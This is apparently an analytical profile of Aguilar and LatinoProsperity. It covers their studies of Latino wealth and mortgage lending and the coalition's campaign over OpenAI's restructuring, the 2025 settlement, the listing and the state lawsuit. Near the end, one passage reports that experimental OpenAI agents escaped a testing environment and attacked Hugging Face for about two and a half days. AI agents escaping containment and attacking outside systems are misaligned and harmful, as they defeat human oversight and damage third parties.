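The public copy of the return omits the donors' names, as federal law allows. Impala's *Latino Prosperity*, a profile in a database of nonprofits, lists three organisations that gave it grants in 2025: the California Healthcare Foundation, the Eva Longoria Foundation and PolicyLink, a research and advocacy group. Impala also puts the largest grant of 2024 at more than $250,000. That would be at least 58 per cent of the year's revenue, but according to a ChatGPT summary on the same page, no funder provided as much as half. By the standard Aguilar applied to OneWest's grants in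 2015, LatinoProsperity should name its main donor for 2024.

### The research on Latino wealth

LatinoProsperity published two large studies in 2025, both with the researcher Marlene Orozco as lead author. Aguilar co-wrote the one on California. Its main finding was that the median Latino household in the state has $52,700 in wealth (what it owns minus what it owes), against $474,800 for the median white household, according to LatinoProsperity's *New Report Finds Latino Wealth Gap in California*. The Latino median is 11 per cent of the white median, compared with 27 per cent nationally.

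Brookings' *Closing the Latino wealth gap* had already published the same $52,700 figure and the same ninefold gap, from a 2021 federal survey. Brookings also found far larger differences between states than the comparison with the national average suggests. White households had 40 times the wealth of Latino households in New York but less than twice as much in Illinois. Later data support the California finding, however. *Wealth in California* (Thorman, 2026) put the 2023 medians at $56,000 and $538,000, a slightly wider gap.

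Income explains only part of the gap between Latino and white households in California, so the study concentrated on assets. The median Latino household earns $99,600 a year, 73 per cent of the white median. The study found that 46 per cent of Latino households own their homes, compared with 66 per cent of white households, and that 38 per cent take part in a retirement plan, compared with 60 per cent. Latino-owned firms with employees grew by 38 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but banks turned down their loan applications more often. Aguilar called for policies to expand home ownership, provide fair capital for entrepreneurs and create good jobs with retirement benefits, but LatinoProsperity left the details to a follow-up report.

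The other study, *Latina Wealth in America*, came out on 9 October 2025 as part of the group's Latina Wealth Initiative. It combined interviews, six roundtables, a review of more than 80 earlier studies and survey records for more than 200,000 Latinas. Latinas earn 27 per cent less than white women after allowing for education and experience, according to LatinoProsperity's *Latest Economic Report Reveals Persistent Wealth Gap for Latinas* (2025). The number of Latina-owned businesses with employees rose by 82 per cent in five years, but these businesses received less than 1 per cent of venture capital. More than half of white women have emergency savings, compared with 35 per cent of Latinas.

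Much of the study's evidence concerns income, despite its title. It reports that Latinas receive an average of $1,345 a year in retirement income and white women $4,411, but Latinas are younger on average, so fewer of them have retired. The group also claimed more than its evidence supports when it argued that legal status drives inequality. It cited the fact that naturalised Latinas earn 38 per cent more than Latinas born in the United States, while those without citizenship earn 67 per cent less. Naturalised and US-born women are both citizens, so something else, perhaps age, must explain the 38 per cent difference.

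In his writing, Aguilar treats the economy as the main concern of Latino voters. In *Latinos Demanded Action, Not Promises, on Economy*, an article for Luz Media after the 2024 election, he argued that their choices should not have surprised anyone, since voters often punish presidents for high inflation at the next election. But his remedies are mostly about building wealth over decades. Many Latinos with little wealth told Brookings that they could not think about building assets until they could count on paying for rent, food and utilities. Aguilar's call for better jobs partly addresses this more immediate concern, but wider access to mortgages does not.

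LatinoProsperity's next study examined mortgages, and Hey Social's *Report reveals major banks are failing Latino homebuyers across California* (2026) covered it on 10 March. The study used the loan records that federal law requires mortgage lenders to report. Latinos make up 37.7 per cent of California's adults and received 31 per cent of its home purchase loans in 2024, a gap that had narrowed. Among the state's 25 biggest lenders, the six banks made 11.4 per cent of their home purchase loans to Latinos, compared with 30.5 per cent for the non-bank lenders, according to HousingWire. Citibank had the lowest share, at 5.3 per cent, and JPMorgan Chase the highest of the banks, at 21 per cent.

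Aguilar said the major banks had "largely turned their backs on this community". The loan shares alone can't show that, because they leave out how many Latinos applied to each bank. Part of the gap between the banks and other lenders may also arise because banks do more of their business in expensive areas where fewer Latinos buy homes. Location can't explain all of it, since within the San Francisco Bay Area the banks' share was 4.7 per cent and the other lenders' was 13.7 per cent.

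LatinoProsperity wanted banks to return to mostly Latino neighbourhoods and set public, measurable targets for lending to Latino buyers, much as Greenlining had once asked of merging banks. It also asked state and federal policymakers to speed up home building and strengthen the Community Reinvestment Act. That federal law covers banks but not independent mortgage companies, which had the better record of lending to Latino buyers. Aguilar could take this as proof that the law is too weak, while a sceptic could conclude that it does little for Latino home buyers.

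## How Aguilar came to challenge OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 its board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says this was because donations could not pay for the computing power and engineers OpenAI needed. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and profits above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned them that its mission took precedence over making a profit.

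By October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at up to $157 billion, and newspapers were reporting that it planned to end this arrangement. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but would no longer control it. Investors had pressed for a change after the nonprofit's board briefly fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and some could demand their money back if OpenAI did not convert in time.

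Aguilar read about OpenAI's proposed restructuring in October 2024 and called Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, and Judith Bell, now its chief impact officer. Bell pointed to a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies.

### The health-care precedent

California law permanently reserves a charity's property for charitable purposes. A charity may sell that property, but it must get fair value and keep the proceeds in charitable use. Charities have no shareholders to object if directors sell for too little, so the state's attorney general oversees these sales on the public's behalf.

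In January 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. After pressure from the attorney general and the state's health plan regulator, it agreed to put more than $3 billion in stock and cash into two new charities outside its control, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. Another insurer, Health Net, had to set up the California Wellness Foundation. It contributed $300 million in cash and 80 per cent of the stock in the new for-profit company, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025).

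In 1996 the legislature passed a law on health-care conversions that required public input, an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, and the attorney general's written consent.

Bell has estimated that the conversions secured $15 billion for charity. The coalition she and Aguilar helped form used a lower figure from a 1997 estimate, about $10 billion for more than 60 foundations. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of OpenAI's valuation in October 2024.

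### The letter and the petition

Aguilar and the San Francisco Foundation commissioned a legal memo and recruited allies. On 29 January 2025, he and Blackwell led 25 others in signing a letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The foundation published the letter as *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025). The heads of the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation signed it, as did Paulina Gonzalez-Brito, Aguilar's old ally from the OneWest fight. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity also signed, and has since often spoken for the coalition alongside Aguilar.

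Six days before the letter, The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office was asking OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit. The signatories thanked Bonta for investigating and urged him to go to court to block the restructuring until an independent valuation and independent governance could protect the assets.

In March, Aguilar, Blackwell and Julián Castro, a former US housing secretary who ran the Latino Community Foundation, met OpenAI executives. The executives were "very eager to get our thoughts on mission" but shared no details, Aguilar told the newsletter Obsolete for its article *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*.

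The coalition filed a formal petition on 9 April, signed by more than 50 organisations, including several labour unions. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) named the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity as the coalition's leaders and noted that a petition, unlike a letter, would oblige the attorney general to respond.

The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) began its legal argument with OpenAI's founding certificate, which dedicated OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into the for-profit company. The petitioners accepted that this was technically lawful, but only because the nonprofit's board remained in control.

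They argued that this control had proved ineffective in November 2023, when people with a financial stake in OpenAI forced the board to take Altman back. The December plan would remove even the formal control. Although OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, the petitioners said California had authority over it because it had built up its assets and did most of its business there.

They wanted Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring and establish the full value of the charitable assets. The assets would then go to one or more nonprofits with independent boards.

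### Aguilar's two questions

Aguilar told Obsolete that the dispute came down to whether OpenAI's nonprofit was truly independent and what its assets were really worth. The second question depends partly on the first, because directors who also answer to the company's investors have little reason to bargain hard with the company.

The coalition was careless about the value of OpenAI's charitable assets. It referred to "up to $300 billion" in such assets in the San Francisco Foundation's press release *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Investors had just valued the whole enterprise at that amount, and they owned claims on much of it. The petitioners themselves complained that the nonprofit could expect no more than 2 per cent of the profits for the foreseeable future. The nonprofit's right to control the company was also worth something, but there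 was no agreed price for it. Aguilar had good reason to ask for an independent valuation, but not to assume that it would be close to $300 billion.

Some petitioners also had an interest in the outcome, since the coalition included foundations and charities of the kind that might manage or receive the money. One of LatinoProsperity's funders, the California HealthCare Foundation, exists because of the Blue Cross settlement. The legal argument does not depend on the petitioners' motives, but a sceptic could reasonably ask who would choose the new nonprofits.

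In April 2025 OpenAI announced a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy, particularly in California. The commission's members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment. Aguilar said the announcement reminded him of 2008, when the financial institutions that had helped crash the economy decided that "the solution was teaching everyone else financial literacy". After OpenAI named the members, he called the commission "a calculated PR stunt".

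The comparison between financial-literacy classes and OpenAI's commission is fair to the extent that the classes did nothing about how banks lent, and OpenAI asked the commission how the nonprofit could use its money, not how much it should receive or whether it should keep control. The comparison fits the commissioners less well, since OpenAI had asked them for advice and they had 90 days to give it.

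OpenAI gave a different account of why it had formed the commission. According to Fortune (2025), the company partly wanted to signal that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". Its lawyers told Bonta that the commission would help OpenAI learn from civic leaders, and that it had asked every petitioner for ideas. But they also wrote that OpenAI had created the commission to further its mission "especially in the face of such detractors", among whom they gave Elon Musk the most prominence. This partly supports Aguilar's view that the commission was a response to criticism, but not his claim that his campaign had helped prompt it.

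Aguilar has said less about AI itself. The January letter he signed called for AI to serve California's communities, especially the most vulnerable. The April petition went further, describing safe AI as OpenAI's charitable mission and citing the danger of machines pursuing badly specified goals. His own comments to Obsolete and in the coalition's press releases were about money, independence and the law, and his case against OpenAI would apply almost unchanged to another kind of nonprofit, such as a hospital. Those comments did not mention AI's possible benefits or harms, although at Oportun he had praised a joint statement that accepted AI in lending if lenders guarded against discrimination.

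### OpenAI's reply

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would appoint its directors and could remove them at any time. In a reply sent to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers said the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". They wrote that the nonprofit was not converting, so the comparison with health insurers failed. They also said it had received fair value for the assets it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation. They argued that a charity may control a business, as the Mozilla Foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

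The petitioners were unfairly accused of a misconception about the nonprofit's loss of control. Obsolete pointed out in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that they had correctly described the plan as it stood when they filed. OpenAI changed the plan almost four weeks later.

The lawyers had a stronger argument about the precedent. The statute they cited covers health facilities, and Blue Cross had also faced a regulator with power over its business, whereas Bonta had to rely on the general law of charities. But the legislature passed that statute only in 1996, three years after Blue Cross moved its business to WellPoint, so the precedent does not depend on the statute alone.

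OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Musk, an early donor who now had a rival AI company, had sued to stop the restructuring. Aguilar forwarded the lawyers' reply to Obsolete, complaining that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk". Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing coalition members to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals".

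The coalition's arguments did overlap with Musk's. In their January letter, Aguilar and his allies had written that the plaintiffs in Musk's lawsuit "argue persuasively" that a company should not enjoy a charity's advantages in its early years and then switch to making a profit. The petitioners also cited Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI dismissed as a sham. But this overlap does not show that the coalition was working for Musk, and OpenAI's lawyers offered no evidence that he had funded or directed it.

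### Money or control

A former OpenAI employee raised a more difficult objection, telling Obsolete that fair market value was "just the wrong question". The nonprofit existed to make sure that people build advanced AI safely, the employee argued, and no sum of money would help it do that better than controlling a leading developer. The employee compared OpenAI's nonprofit to one devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology that held a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked what price it should sell for.

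Michael Dorff and Rose Chan Loui of UCLA's law school took a similar view. Dorff could not think of any amount of money that would leave the nonprofit better able to pursue its mission, and Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless". A separate group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees also opposed a transfer of control in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025).

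The objection exposes a weakness in the health-care precedent. A foundation that receives $3 billion from an insurer can spend it on health, which was the insurer's original purpose. With $100 billion from OpenAI, a foundation could pay for schools, clinics or AI safety research, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. The coalition's demand for independence does not solve this, because the coalition's press release called for OpenAI to transfer the "assessed value" of the assets to independent nonprofits, which would give them money but no vote on the company's decisions.

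Aguilar's best answer is what happened in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its full legal control to fire Altman, but he was back within days. If investors and staff can overturn the board's most important decision, its control may be worth less in practice than money under genuinely independent control. This argument is persuasive about the board as it was then, but a stronger board might have used the same powers more effectively.

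OpenAI's change of plan in May therefore did more to meet the former employee's objection than to meet Aguilar's demands. But critics thought the new form of control was weaker than the old one. Under the old company agreement, the mission came before profit. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must instead balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. Obsolete reported that legal scholars could not find any case in which a court had held such a corporation liable for neglecting its public purpose.

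### The 2025 settlement

The coalition kept up its campaign after the May announcement. By September, Aguilar and Bracy were helping to run it under the name EyesOnOpenAI, according to *The quest to keep OpenAI honest*, Heath's introduction to their interview on The Verge's Decoder podcast.

California Attorney General Bonta allowed the restructuring to go ahead on 28 October 2025, subject to conditions. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions that would keep the charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and keep OpenAI in California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent in the new company and kept control of its board.

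The settlement gave Aguilar little of what he had asked for. He and Bracy later complained that no independent appraiser had confirmed that 26 per cent was a fair exchange. The foundation and the company also had largely the same directors, which led Bell to tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

Bonta had required the foundation to add one director who did not sit on the company's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That left nine of its 11 directors on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned review of the settlement's first year, very probably by the coalition.

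OpenAI has also given grants to some coalition members. The OpenAI Foundation's main programme for community groups awarded $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026, after a first round of the same size in 2025, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The grants are unrestricted, but a group that hopes for another grant may still hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

The coalition as a whole remained critical, writing to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". EyesOnOpenAI has also urged him to revisit the agreement, citing new evidence from a lawsuit. Lia Russell of The Sacramento Bee reported that the coalition then asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, which the coalition called evidence of "self-dealing". Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the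 director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras.

### The share sale and the state's lawsuit

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). On 22 July, Aguilar and Bracy called on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its structure. They made their case in the Fortune article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026).

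They explained that the foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles do not define. This stock is separate from its 26 per cent stake, so the foundation could sell every ordinary share and still control the board. The law also requires it to put its mission ahead of the share price. If a court or regulator decided that 26 per cent was too little, it could order the company to give the foundation more equity, at the other shareholders' expense.

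Aguilar had until then spoken for the public as the owner of the charitable assets, but now he was warning investors that the public's claim might cost them money. The article also seems to conflict with the coalition's complaint that the foundation is too close to the company to restrain it. Both can be true if the foundation has powers that its present directors are unlikely to use, because a new board or a court could still enforce them. The article ends by stating that OpenAI broke the law, which goes beyond the "unresolved legal questions" it describes earlier.

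Aguilar and Bracy also reported that Bonta's office, responding to a public records request, had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation covered. Bonta has since taken OpenAI to court, but over cybersecurity. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

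California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company, which gives some weight to Aguilar's warning that the foundation's role carries legal risk. But he brought the case under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so even if he wins, the court may not consider whether the foundation received a fair price.
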